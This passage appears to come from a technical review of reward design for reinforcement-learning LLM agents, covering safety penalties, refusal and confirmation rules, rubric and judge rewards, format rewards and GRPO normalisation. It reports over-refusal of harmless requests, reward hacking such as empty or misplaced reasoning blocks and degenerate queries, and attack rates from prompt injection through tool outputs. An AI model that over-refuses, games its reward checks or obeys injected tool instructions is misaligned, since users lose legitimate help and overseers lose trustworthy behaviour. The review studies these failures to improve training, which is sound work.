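A judge rated each query's safety from 0 to 100. The trained Qwen model scored 72.3 without the forced search and between 22.7 and 46.0 with different versions of it. The paper's headline figure is a 68.6% drop in safety relative to the instruction-tuned model, but this matches the trained model's own drop from 72.3 to 22.7 when forced to search. The instruction-tuned model scored about 37 when forced to search first, so reinforcement learning caused a much smaller drop than 68.6%. The trained models were still consistently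 less safe than the instruction-tuned ones under the same conditions.

The remedy is a penalty computed from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network produces as it reads text. Before training, the researchers recorded the instruction-tuned Qwen model's activations on harmful requests, at the marker that opens a search. They compared cases where they had forced an early search with cases where the model had chosen a safe one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$ associated with harmful searches. During training, a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model reads each rollout up to the same marker and produces activations $h$. The reward is

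$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \hat h \cdot \hat d)$$

where the hats mean that both vectors are scaled to length 1, and λ is 16. About 10% of Qwen's harmless training queries fell on the harmful side, with an average value of about 0.04. Such a query costs 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, a large deduction when a correct answer earns 1. Because the copy stops reading at the marker, the penalty depends on the reasoning before the query and not on the query's own words.

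The researchers forced an early search in all of these tests:

| Score out of 100 | Qwen 7B before RL | Qwen 7B after RL with penalty | Llama 3B before RL | Llama 3B after RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Safety of the answer | 74.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Safety of the queries | 37.0 | 39.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

The penalty restored the models to roughly their original level of safety, which was not high. Ordinary training raised question-answering accuracy, and Yang and colleagues report that adding the penalty lowered it very little, though they show this in a chart without exact figures. Accuracy on factual questions does not measure whether the models had begun refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

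To isolate the penalty, the researchers replaced $d$ with a random direction, and the safety gain disappeared. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive value along the random direction, so the penalty was always zero. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty helped, but not that it had to use $d$. Reversing the random direction would have been a better test because it would have penalised every query. In another experiment, they trained only on harmful requests, with the penalty and no task reward. The model either stopped searching or sent the literal word "query" to the search engine.

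### A different rule for each kind of request

A more direct approach is to include harmful requests in training and reward the agent for handling them properly. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, label every training example in advance, and the label determines what earns the reward:

| Training example | What earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|
| Harmless request | A valid tool call, without asking for confirmation |
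| Malicious request | No tool call, and a reply that a classifier recognises as a refusal |
| Sensitive request, such as deleting temporary files | Asking the user to confirm, then doing as the user says |
| Tool output containing malicious instructions | Alerting the user and asking, then doing as the user says |

The full reward is a product,

$$R = \text{EOS} \times \text{THINK} \times R_{\text{label}}$$

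where EOS is 1 if the response ends properly and THINK is 1 if the tags around the reasoning match. Immediate refusal earns 1 on malicious requests and 0 on everything else, so refusing everything is a poor strategy if the training data are balanced. The simulated user approves or denies each confirmation at random, so an agent that asks and then always proceeds is right only half the time.

Sha and colleagues added the refusal classifier late. When they penalised only the tag that marks a tool call, the model still tried to call tools without the tag.

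Results for models trained with all four rules:

| Test | 7B untrained | 7B trained | 14B untrained | 14B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests handled correctly, own test | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Sensitive requests handled correctly, own test | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Risky requests handled correctly, Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| Successful attacks through tool outputs, InjecAgent | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
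| Correct tool calls, Berkeley leaderboard | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Correct tool calls, live part of the leaderboard | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The near-perfect scores come from tests that the researchers built themselves, using the same categories as in training. Gains on the public safety benchmarks are much smaller, and the larger model lost 28 and 33 points on the two tool-use tests. Sha and colleagues conclude that the agents remain useful, citing the larger model's improvement from 75.0 to 94.6 on their own utility test, but the public results make that conclusion hard to accept. Over-caution may explain part of the tool-use losses, though the study does not report how often the agents refused harmless requests.

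No ablation removes an individual safety rule. The closest comparison is with models trained only on the rules for user requests. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this training raised the success rate of InjecAgent attacks from 12.4% to 51.4%, so it evidently didn't generalize to malicious tool outputs. Adding the rule for those outputs reduced the rate to 3.0%. In the smaller model, the additional rule made almost no difference on the same test.

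### Scoring the parts of a rollout

Under these rules, an agent that asks for confirmation but then ignores the answer gets the same zero as one that never asks. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead gives partial credit by scoring four aspects of each rollout: the choice of tools, their arguments, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for each task in advance. Code then checks every item except whether a reply counts as a refusal, which a judge decides.

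If the rollout satisfies a share $p_i$ of the items for aspect $i$, and that aspect has weight $w_i$, the rubric score is

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The training code subtracts 0.6 if the model leaves its reasoning empty, because a policy might otherwise drop the reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety items. A rollout that runs out of tokens before finishing gets a flat −0.5, since the checklist can't reliably score an incomplete attempt.

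With these penalties, an agent can score higher by running to the token limit than by finishing. A finished rollout that satisfies less than a quarter of the weighted checklist scores below −0.5, the score for reaching the limit. If the agent omits its reasoning, finishing scores higher only if it satisfies more than 55% of the checklist. Loye and colleagues don't test other values for either penalty, so it's unclear whether this mattered in practice.

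They compared the rubric with two simpler rewards on the same tasks. One adapts the labelled rules of Sha and colleagues but drops the confirmation step, and the other uses a safety classifier's verdict on the whole rollout. In the table, harm is the average over four safety benchmarks (lower is better), and tool use is accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B harm | Qwen3-8B tool use | Qwen3-14B harm | Qwen3-14B tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash harm | GLM-4.7-Flash tool use |
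|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Labelled rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

Two of the three rewards, all but the rubric, left GLM-4.7-Flash producing repetitive text or unable to call tools at all, and the same thing happened with two further random seeds. The rubric looks like the worst of the three when they are compared on harm alone. The mix of tasks may have contributed to the failures, since 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful. Under the labelled rules, an agent that always refused would have received full marks on 85% of the training tasks.

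For the Qwen models, the rubric beat the labelled rules by 8.3 points on the smaller model but only 1.6 on the larger. Both rewards lowered tool-use scores by a few points. The leaderboard consists of ordinary function calls, so it would miss refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Loye and colleagues report no separate rate for those refusals.

Loye and colleagues ran the clearest ablation of safety terms. They retrained the smaller Qwen model four times, leaving out one aspect of the rubric each time. Removing the response-safety items lowered the safety score from 84.1 with the full rubric to 72.1, and removing the tool-choice items lowered it to 78.4. Both sets of items therefore made the agent safer, with almost no measured effect on its tool use.

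Removing the argument-safety items had the opposite effect, raising safety to 90.3 and lowering tool use from 79.5 to 75.7, so this term seems to have worked more like a reward for competence. Removing the helpfulness term lowered tool use by 2.1 points and slightly raised safety, as one would expect if the term had been limiting over-refusal. These differences are small, and confirming them would require repeated runs.

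### Letting a judge compare whole rollouts

A person or model writing a checklist must decide in advance what safe behaviour looks like. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with MOSAIC. At each step the agent plans, optionally writes a safety check, and then acts or calls a special refusal tool that ends the task. An LLM judge reads two complete rollouts of the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie.

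Training uses four rollouts per task, so the judge makes six comparisons. A win is worth 1 point and a tie 0.5. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fmt}} - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L - 400}{400}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ is the total from the comparisons (0 to 3), $r_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format (0 to 2), and $L$ is the number of tokens in a turn.

If a user asks the agent to blackmail a colleague, one rollout might refuse immediately, another might refuse after reading the colleague's private messages, and two might comply in much the same way. A judge that compares the four rollouts and divides six points among them might award 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A pass-or-fail judge might score both refusals the same, and if all four rollouts refused, it would produce a dead group, with no difference in reward to learn from. The comparative judge can still favour a rollout that refuses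 without reading private messages. But because it always awards six points in total, the least harmful rollout earns a positive alignment score even when all four do harm.

The length penalty can outweigh these comparisons. Before training, the Qwen3-4B model averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on harmless tasks, and a turn of that length loses 1.93 points, almost as much as two wins are worth.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the models on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. The last column comes from a separate benchmark, Agent Security Bench:

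| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

Training improved the models in different ways. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training, and afterwards it was much more useful but also somewhat more harmful. Qwen3-4B completed far more tasks after training, probably partly because its turns were much shorter, but it also refused more harmless ones. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a version without the length penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

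Only Qwen2.5-7B became much less harmful without refusing many more harmless tasks. Even that result is uncertain, because in six repeat runs the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

None of the ablations removes the judge's score, but one replaces the comparisons with a pass-or-fail judge. With that judge, the harm score was 0.14 and the model refused 79% of harmful tasks, both within the range of the repeat runs. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 44% of the time, up from 33%, which is probably a real difference. Removing the written safety check reduced refusals more, from 87% to 59% on harmful tasks and from 15% to 7% on harmless ones.

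Some of the benefit may not need training. With the same instructions and refusal tool but no change to its weights, GPT-4o went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing 92% of them. It also began refusing 19% of the harmless ones.

### Paying for a helpful answer

Models can refuse on very thin grounds. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", a model that had learned to reason from memorised safety rules treated the question as possible harassment and declined. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, use this example to argue for keeping the rules in an external document that the model can consult when it needs to. Their reward pays explicitly for answering prompts that are sensitive but harmless:

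$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

The safety reward $R_s$ is 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt and 0.5 for a safe response to a sensitive one. The compliance reward $R_c$ adds 1.0 for answering a sensitive prompt and doesn't apply to harmful prompts. Each faulty request to the rule-lookup tool adds 0.4 to $P_r$. The factor $P_h$ sets the whole reward to zero if the model claims to have consulted rules it never looked up, and $P_f$ penalises malformed output.

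For a well-formed response, the formula gives:

| Response | Harmful prompt | Sensitive but harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe, helpful answer | n/a | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 |
| Best response, after one faulty lookup | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Any response that invents a lookup | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to a prompt being harmful. Refusing earns $1.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + q$ on average, while answering earns $1.5(1-q)$, assuming the answer is safe whenever the prompt is harmless. Refusing is better only if $q$ is above 0.4. Without the compliance reward, answering would earn just $0.5(1-q)$, and refusing would be better for any $q$ above 0.

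Under GRPO the threshold is closer to 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between the 1.5-point reward gap on harmful prompts and the 1.0-point gap on sensitive ones. The compliance term matters even more here because, without it, refusals and safe answers to a sensitive prompt would all score 0.5 and provide no learning signal, while training on harmful prompts would still push the model toward refusing.

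One weakness is that an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt earns a reward of 1.0, while a refusal earns only 0.5. Multiplying the compliance reward by the safety verdict would fix this, since an unsafe answer would then earn nothing.

The results for Qwen3-4B, each averaged over five benchmarks, are:

| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 6.0% |
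| Demonstrations only | 96.0% | 16.3% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 99.1% | 4.4% |
| Demonstrations, then the paper's variant of GRPO | 98.9% | 6.0% |

Within a group, the variant gives more weight to consulting the rules or answering directly, whichever is rarer. Reinforcement learning clearly undid most of the over-refusal that the demonstrations had introduced. It is less clear that the final model refuses no more than the untrained one, although both average 6.0% across the five benchmarks. On OR-Bench-Hard, the refusal rate fell from 19.8% to 6.0%, but the sensitive training prompts came from the same family of data. On the other four benchmarks, the average rate rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. The reward and the evaluation also used the same family of safety classifiers, so a classifier's blind spots could have inflated both.

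No experiment removes the safety or the compliance reward, so the evidence for the compliance term is mostly the arithmetic above. Wang and colleagues tested another term, a penalty of 0.1 for consulting the rules on sensitive prompts. Within 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting them on such prompts entirely. In groups where every answer is safe and helpful, normalisation magnifies even this small penalty. Over-refusal was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO (5.5% against 4.4%), and safety hardly differed.

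### Charging only for the worst failure

An agent can also do harm by leaving something out. If a patient hints at suicidal thoughts and a medical agent never follows up, the transcript contains no harmful sentence for a filter to catch. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a Gemini model to interview simulated patients, with a reward that covers omissions as well as dangerous advice. An LLM evaluator gives each interview a clinical score between 0 and 1 and checks it for two groups of failures:

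| Critical safety flags | Penalty | Flags for difficult or adversarial cases | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous treatment for this patient | 3.0 | Missed warning sign | 2.0 |
| Invented information | 2.0 | Boundary violation | 2.0 |
| Treatment plan revealed too early | 2.0 | Missed critical question | 1.5 |
| Diagnosis settled too early | 2.0 | Urgency underestimated | 1.5 |

The reward triples the clinical score and subtracts only the largest penalty from each group, along with a term $E$ for technical errors and overlong interviews:

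$$R = \text{clip}\big(3R_{\text{clinical}} - \max_i F_{\text{crit},i} - \max_j F_{\text{red},j} - E,\ -6,\ 3\big)$$

Applying only the largest penalty prevents a single mistake from counting several times. Suppose an otherwise good interview has a clinical score of 0.7, worth 2.1 points, but the agent never asks about suicidal thoughts. By this one omission, it misses a warning sign, misses a critical question and underestimates the urgency. Adding all three penalties would take off 5.0 points and leave −2.9. An equally good interview that ended with a dangerous prescription would lose 3.0 points and score −0.9, so the unasked question would be penalized much more than the prescription. With only the largest penalty applied, the first interview scores 0.1, which is higher than the score for the interview with the dangerous prescription.

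Summing the penalties would also push many bad interviews down to the floor of −6, where GRPO would treat them all as equally bad. All eight penalties total 16 points, while the two largest total 5.

The disadvantage is that further failures in the same group add no penalty. For example, once an agent has missed a warning sign, underestimating the urgency does not increase its penalty. The clinical score partly compensates for this, because it includes separate items for urgency and risk assessment.

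Schmidgall and colleagues tested the agent on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Training reduced the share of cases in which the agent underestimated the urgency from 30.5% to 12.9%. Missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%, and dangerous treatments from 6.2% to 0.8%. The headline results don't include how often the agent sent patients to emergency care unnecessarily, which would be the closest equivalent of over-refusal.

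As the agent became safer, it also performed better clinically and asked far more questions. On 127 other simulated patients, its clinical score rose from 0.38 to 0.71. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with human role-players rated it above the untrained model in 77% of matched cases. In those interviews, it took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model. Longer interviews give an agent more chances to uncover a hidden crisis, so rewarding the clinical score alone might have produced much of the improvement in safety. The study doesn't test a version without the safety flags.

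## Format rewards: paying for well-formed output

Many developers reward well-formed output directly because a formatting error can stop an agent from completing its task. A person may not notice a missing closing bracket in a chatbot's reply, but software can't parse a tool call with the same error, so the tool never runs. Without its tools, an agent can't find a bug or edit a file, and it has almost no chance of earning the outcome reward.

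The problem is worst in small models. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song et al., 2025) compared a small model with a 235-billion-parameter one on problems that require tools. The small model's calls were malformed or raised an error 31.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the large model. It answered 73.2% of problems correctly when all its calls worked but only 43.4% after an invalid call, while the large model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Harder problems may cause both invalid calls and wrong answers, but the large model's small drop suggests that the small model also recovers poorly from errors.

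### What a format check looks at

Suppose a coding agent wants to run one file of tests, and its tools expect calls in JSON. This call is valid:

```
{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"path": "tests/test_dates.py"}}
```

This one lacks the final brace:

```
{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"path": "tests/test_dates.py"}
```

A format check parses the text as JSON, then confirms that the result contains the name of an available tool and a set of arguments. The first call earns 1 and the second earns 0. A call with a misspelled file path would also earn 1, because the check covers only the structure.

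Other checks cover the whole rollout. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained agents that put their reasoning, search queries and final answer in separate pairs of tags. The environment adds the search results in a fourth pair. The check first counts the opening and closing tags, then reads through the rollout in order. Reasoning must come first, followed by either a search or the answer. Each search must be followed by its results and then more reasoning, and the rollout must end with an answer. A rollout with any text outside the tags fails.

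This check is stricter than the search engine requires. A rollout with a stray sentence between two blocks fails, although the search would still run. An agent can therefore answer correctly in a rollout that counts as malformed, and the developer has to decide how much reward such a rollout should get.

*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer 1 point and subtracts 1 point if the rollout breaks any format rule. Its agent delegates work to other models, so the rules also require it to name an existing model and skill. A correct answer in a malformed rollout scores 0, the same as a wrong answer in a well-formed one.

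### From readable reasoning to working searches

Current format rewards largely follow *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek trained a base model, which had learned to predict text but not been instruction-tuned, to solve mathematics and coding problems without tools. To the accuracy reward it added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning clearly separated so that people could read and analyse it.

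The model's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for the next version DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the intended language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

For a search agent, the tags also determine whether a search happens at all. Jin and colleagues tested how much a format reward helps in this setting, using the following reward:

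$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, valid format} \\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{correct answer, invalid format} \\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, valid format} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, invalid format} \end{cases}$$

The reward in the four cases is a weighted average, $(1-\lambda_f)\,O + \lambda_f F$, where the outcome $O$ and the format score $F$ are each 0 or 1. With $\lambda_f = 0.2$, a correct answer in a malformed rollout receives 0.8 and a wrong answer in a well-formed one receives 0.2. When $\lambda_f$ exceeds 0.5, the wrong answer in a well-formed rollout receives more.

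### What the format reward added

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, starting from both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, with PPO and with GRPO. The table shows the share of exact-match answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Size and algorithm | Base, outcome only | Base, with format | Instruction-tuned, outcome only | Instruction-tuned, with format |
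|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.433 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

The format reward added an average of 4.0 percentage points across the six base-model comparisons and 0.1 across the six instruction-tuned ones. It lowered the score in four of the twelve comparisons, three of them with instruction-tuned models, although Jin and colleagues write that it consistently improves performance.

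The format reward's average benefit to base models falls from 7.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 3.7 at 7 billion and 0.5 at 14 billion. This fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that base models are poor at following instructions for calling the search engine. Instruction-tuned models mostly follow these instructions already, so they gain less from the reward.

For the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO, the format reward added about 2 points on each of the three benchmarks of simple questions and 13 points on average on the four benchmarks whose questions combine several facts. An agent needs more than one working search for many of the latter questions, so malformed queries lower its score more.

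The 4-point average is best treated as approximate. Jin and colleagues tried four weights and kept the best for each model size, while the outcome-only version had no weight to tune, which favours the format reward. Some runs also collapsed, and for those they reported the last checkpoint before the collapse, so a low outcome-only score may reflect an unstable run. Still, gains of 7 to 9 points in three of the four comparisons on smaller base models are hard to explain by tuning alone.

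Instruction tuning was not a good substitute for the format reward in this study. The base model trained with the format reward beat both versions of the instruction-tuned model in every row of the table, though by only 0.3 points in the closest case.

### How large the weight should be

Jin and colleagues varied the weight of the format reward for the 7-billion-parameter base model, trained with PPO. A small weight had no useful effect, while a very large one made the model overfit to the format and answer less accurately. Larger weights also made the training reward rise sooner. This doesn't necessarily mean the model learned faster, because the training reward includes the format score. With a weight of 0.8, a model earns most of the reward as soon as it learns to use the tags.

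This sweep is more useful as a warning about large weights than as an estimate of the benefit. Even with the chosen weight of 0.4, this model's average was only 0.3 points higher than with outcome-only training.

The result may not carry over to GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, normalisation cancels the format weight, as it does the size of a small penalty. A base model that rarely answers correctly will therefore learn the format as strongly from a small weight as from a large one.

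### Paying for relevant search results

Once an agent can search, a developer could also pay it for finding the right page. Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when the agent's answer was wrong and its format valid, but the correct answer appeared in the retrieved text. Their tests on base models show no consistent gain:

| Model and algorithm | Format and outcome | With retrieval reward added |
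|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Increasing the weight on the retrieval reward made performance worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, since finding the right page makes a correct answer more likely. Their retrieval reward also narrows the gap in reward between a right answer and a wrong answer that follows a good search.

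Wang and colleagues' retrieval reward helped more when they dropped it after the first stage of training than when they kept it throughout. Together, the two studies suggest that a retrieval reward is more useful for getting an agent to search well early in training than as a permanent part of the reward.

### When the agent doesn't make the call

A format reward can't reinforce a tool call that the policy never tries. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from *DeepSeek-R1*'s outputs. It seldom called the search engine early in training, which they attribute to weak instruction following. With GRPO, training collapsed and the model averaged 0.100, compared with 0.420 for the ordinary base model. With PPO, it learned slowly and reached 0.344.

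Their format check could not have corrected this, because a rollout that goes straight from reasoning to an answer is valid. Allowing such rollouts would also matter if the tool were poor. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues replaced the search results with random passages, and the agent soon stopped searching. That was sensible, and a format reward would not have discouraged it.

For models that can't yet make working calls, Choi and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

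### Strict and flexible requirements

A developer can require a tool call to be valid or, more strictly, to match a reference. Choi and colleagues compared these requirements when training small models with recorded solutions from a larger teacher model. Their strict reward, adapted from the ToolRL reward of Qian and colleagues, is for following the teacher's sequence of calls. Their flexible reward gives 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.3 for using the same set of tools as the teacher in any order, and 0.1 if every call runs without an error.

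They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version, then also tested it on general tool use and on questions that require retrieval:

| What earns reward | Mathematics | Tool use | Retrieval questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 25.94 | 30.71 | 18.22 |
| Correct answer and strict matching | 26.37 | 29.92 | 15.61 |
| Correct answer, strict matching and valid calls | 26.82 | 30.47 | 18.19 |
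| Correct answer, same tools and valid calls | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 |

Strict matching helped slightly on the kind of problem used in training and hurt on the other two kinds. The flexible version did best on all three, which agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that partial credit helps. Most of the gaps are only a point or two, and Choi and colleagues trained each version once.

Invalid calls fell to nearly zero in every version that included the reward for valid calls, while the error rate stayed unstable in versions without it. Removing this reward from the flexible reward lowered the score on retrieval questions from 21.08 to 18.62. Tripling its weight from 0.1 to 0.3 brought no further gain (20.86). GRPO's normalisation may explain why 0.1 was enough.

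As written, the formula for the valid-call reward also rewards an agent that makes no calls. Agents trained without a reward for using the teacher's tools drifted toward avoiding tools, whether or not valid calls were rewarded. Adding a reward for using the teacher's tools prevented this mild form of the inaction trap here.

### Lowering the weight during training

Because a model usually learns the format before it learns the task, some developers reduce the format weight over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, train tool-using models with

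$$R(\tau,t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[w_{\text{fmt}}(t)\,R_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{corr}}(t)\,R_{\text{corr}} + R_{\text{len}}\big]$$

The format score is 0 or 1, the correctness score runs from 0 to 1, and the last term rewards a reasonable length. During training, the format weight falls from 3 to 2 while the correctness weight rises from 2 to 3. The maximum reward stays at 2.

Suppose one of four attempts is malformed and scores zero for correctness, two are well-formed but half right, and one is fully right. If their lengths are equally good, the advantages are:

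| Attempt | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | −1.69 | −1.63 |
| Half right (each of two) | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Fully right | 0.91 | 1.09 |

The penalty for malformed output hardly changes, but the gap between a half-right and a fully right call grows from 0.52 to 0.82. When every attempt in a group is well-formed, the format score cancels out, so the schedule usually makes even less difference, and GRPO already does some of what the declining weight is meant to do.

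Zhang and colleagues also give the model more specific feedback on format errors than a score. When a call is malformed, their system writes a parser-style error message naming the rule the call broke. It adds the failed call and the message to the conversation, then samples several new attempts from that point. For calls that are well-formed but wrong, a separate model writes the error message.

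The model can then learn to repair errors as well as avoid them. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley tool-use benchmark, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75% and its error recovery rate by 5.7 points. These gains are evidence that the recovery training helps, but not that the declining weight does.

### Satisfying the check without doing the work

A model can pass a format check with an empty or useless block of reasoning inside the right tags. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two exploits in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. In one, the reasoning block only states the answer. In the other, the model writes its reasoning before the opening tag, where the instructions don't allow it.

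To discourage the first exploit, Tarek and Beheshti compare the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" and subtract a penalty if the meaning is too similar. For the second, they subtract a fixed amount when too many words come before the reasoning tag. They tested 3-billion-parameter models on 200 questions from each of two datasets, one of them the source of the training questions:

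| Model and training | Violations, familiar dataset | Violations, new dataset | Accuracy, familiar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 60% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained without the penalties | 23% | 45% | 34% |
| Qwen, trained with the penalties | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Llama, untrained | 3% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama, trained without the penalties | 11% | 32% | 41% |
| Llama, trained with the penalties | 6% | 36% | 42% |

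The penalties seem to have worked well for Qwen. For Llama, they reduced violations on the familiar dataset but not on the new one, where the penalised model did worst. Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same kinds of checks they used as penalties. A model could pass the similarity check by padding its reasoning with irrelevant text, and the violation rate would not show this.

Adding more format rules is unlikely to solve the problem, since a rule about structure can't detect whether the reasoning supports the answer. For an agent, it is safer to keep the format reward small enough that a well-formatted failure always receives much less reward than a success.

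### Keeping or dropping the format reward

The best argument for dropping the format reward is that a capable model may not need it. *STVG-R1* (2026) describes training a vision model to locate objects in videos, with tags around its reasoning and answer. The training curves were nearly identical with and without the format reward, because the starting model already handled the tags. The outcome reward alone also discourages malformed calls when they make some rollouts in a group fail while others succeed.

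But instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model can handle an unfamiliar format. In *Atlas*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model to send each question to a suitable pair of model and tool. Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 53.3%, which they attribute to malformed calls that disrupted later steps. Some of the drops on individual tests are based on few questions, such as the 10-point drop on a 30-problem mathematics test, but the overall loss is still much larger than any Jin and colleagues saw in instruction-tuned models. One likely reason is that a call in *Atlas* must name a valid pair, while a search agent only has to put tags around a query.

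Agents that operate a graphical interface also depend on exact syntax. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), removing the format reward lowered a small agent's average over eight benchmarks from 53.42 to 52.18. Individual scores changed a lot in both directions. They fell on four benchmarks, by more than 8 points on two of them, and rose on the other four. Removing the initial training on demonstrations hurt performance more than removing the format reward. *MetaForge* (2026) reports that, for an agent that finds, adapts and writes its own tools, format was the most important of three auxiliary rewards. Without it, the agent more often made calls that the software couldn't parse.

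Most of these 2026 systems keep a format term, usually a simple pass-or-fail check. *Each Prompt Matters* uses one to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which earns 1 point for reasoning followed by either valid tool calls or a text reply. As in ToolRL, a correctness score with a much wider range dominates the total.

Keeping the format check takes little computation, and under GRPO it has no effect on a group when every rollout passes. But if all five rollouts in a group solve the task and one contains a stray sentence outside the tags, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.0 and the others get 0.5. Training then makes a correct solution less likely because of a harmless sentence. Developers can avoid this by checking only what the software needs to run the call.

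## Combining the components: weights, gates and normalisation

Under GRPO, a format bonus of 0.1 can reinforce a failed attempt as strongly as an outcome reward of 1 reinforces a successful one. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and only one is well-formed, so their rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the well-formed failure an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same advantages that one correct attempt and three failures would get.

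The weights in a composite reward therefore don't tell a developer how much each component influences training. Let component $k$ have weight $w_k$, and let $r_{k,i}$ be its score for rollout $i$. If $R$ is the weighted total, GRPO's advantage is a sum over components:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\text{std}(r_k)}{\text{std}(R)} \cdot \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The first fraction is the component's effective weight in that group. It depends on the written weight, but also on how much the component and the total vary among the rollouts. With an outcome weight of 1 and a format weight of 0.1, the effective weights differ widely between groups:

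| Group of four attempts | Outcome | Format |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, one is well-formed | 0 | 1 |
| One succeeds; it and one failure are well-formed | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| All succeed, one is malformed | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the effective weights are close to the written ones. In the other rows only the format varies, so it would determine the whole update even with a weight of 0.001. Groups with identical outcomes made up more than a third of Zhai and Wang's sample of household tasks. A developer can calculate effective weights from the rewards logged during training and see early on if a minor component has become the main one.

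### A small reward that took over training

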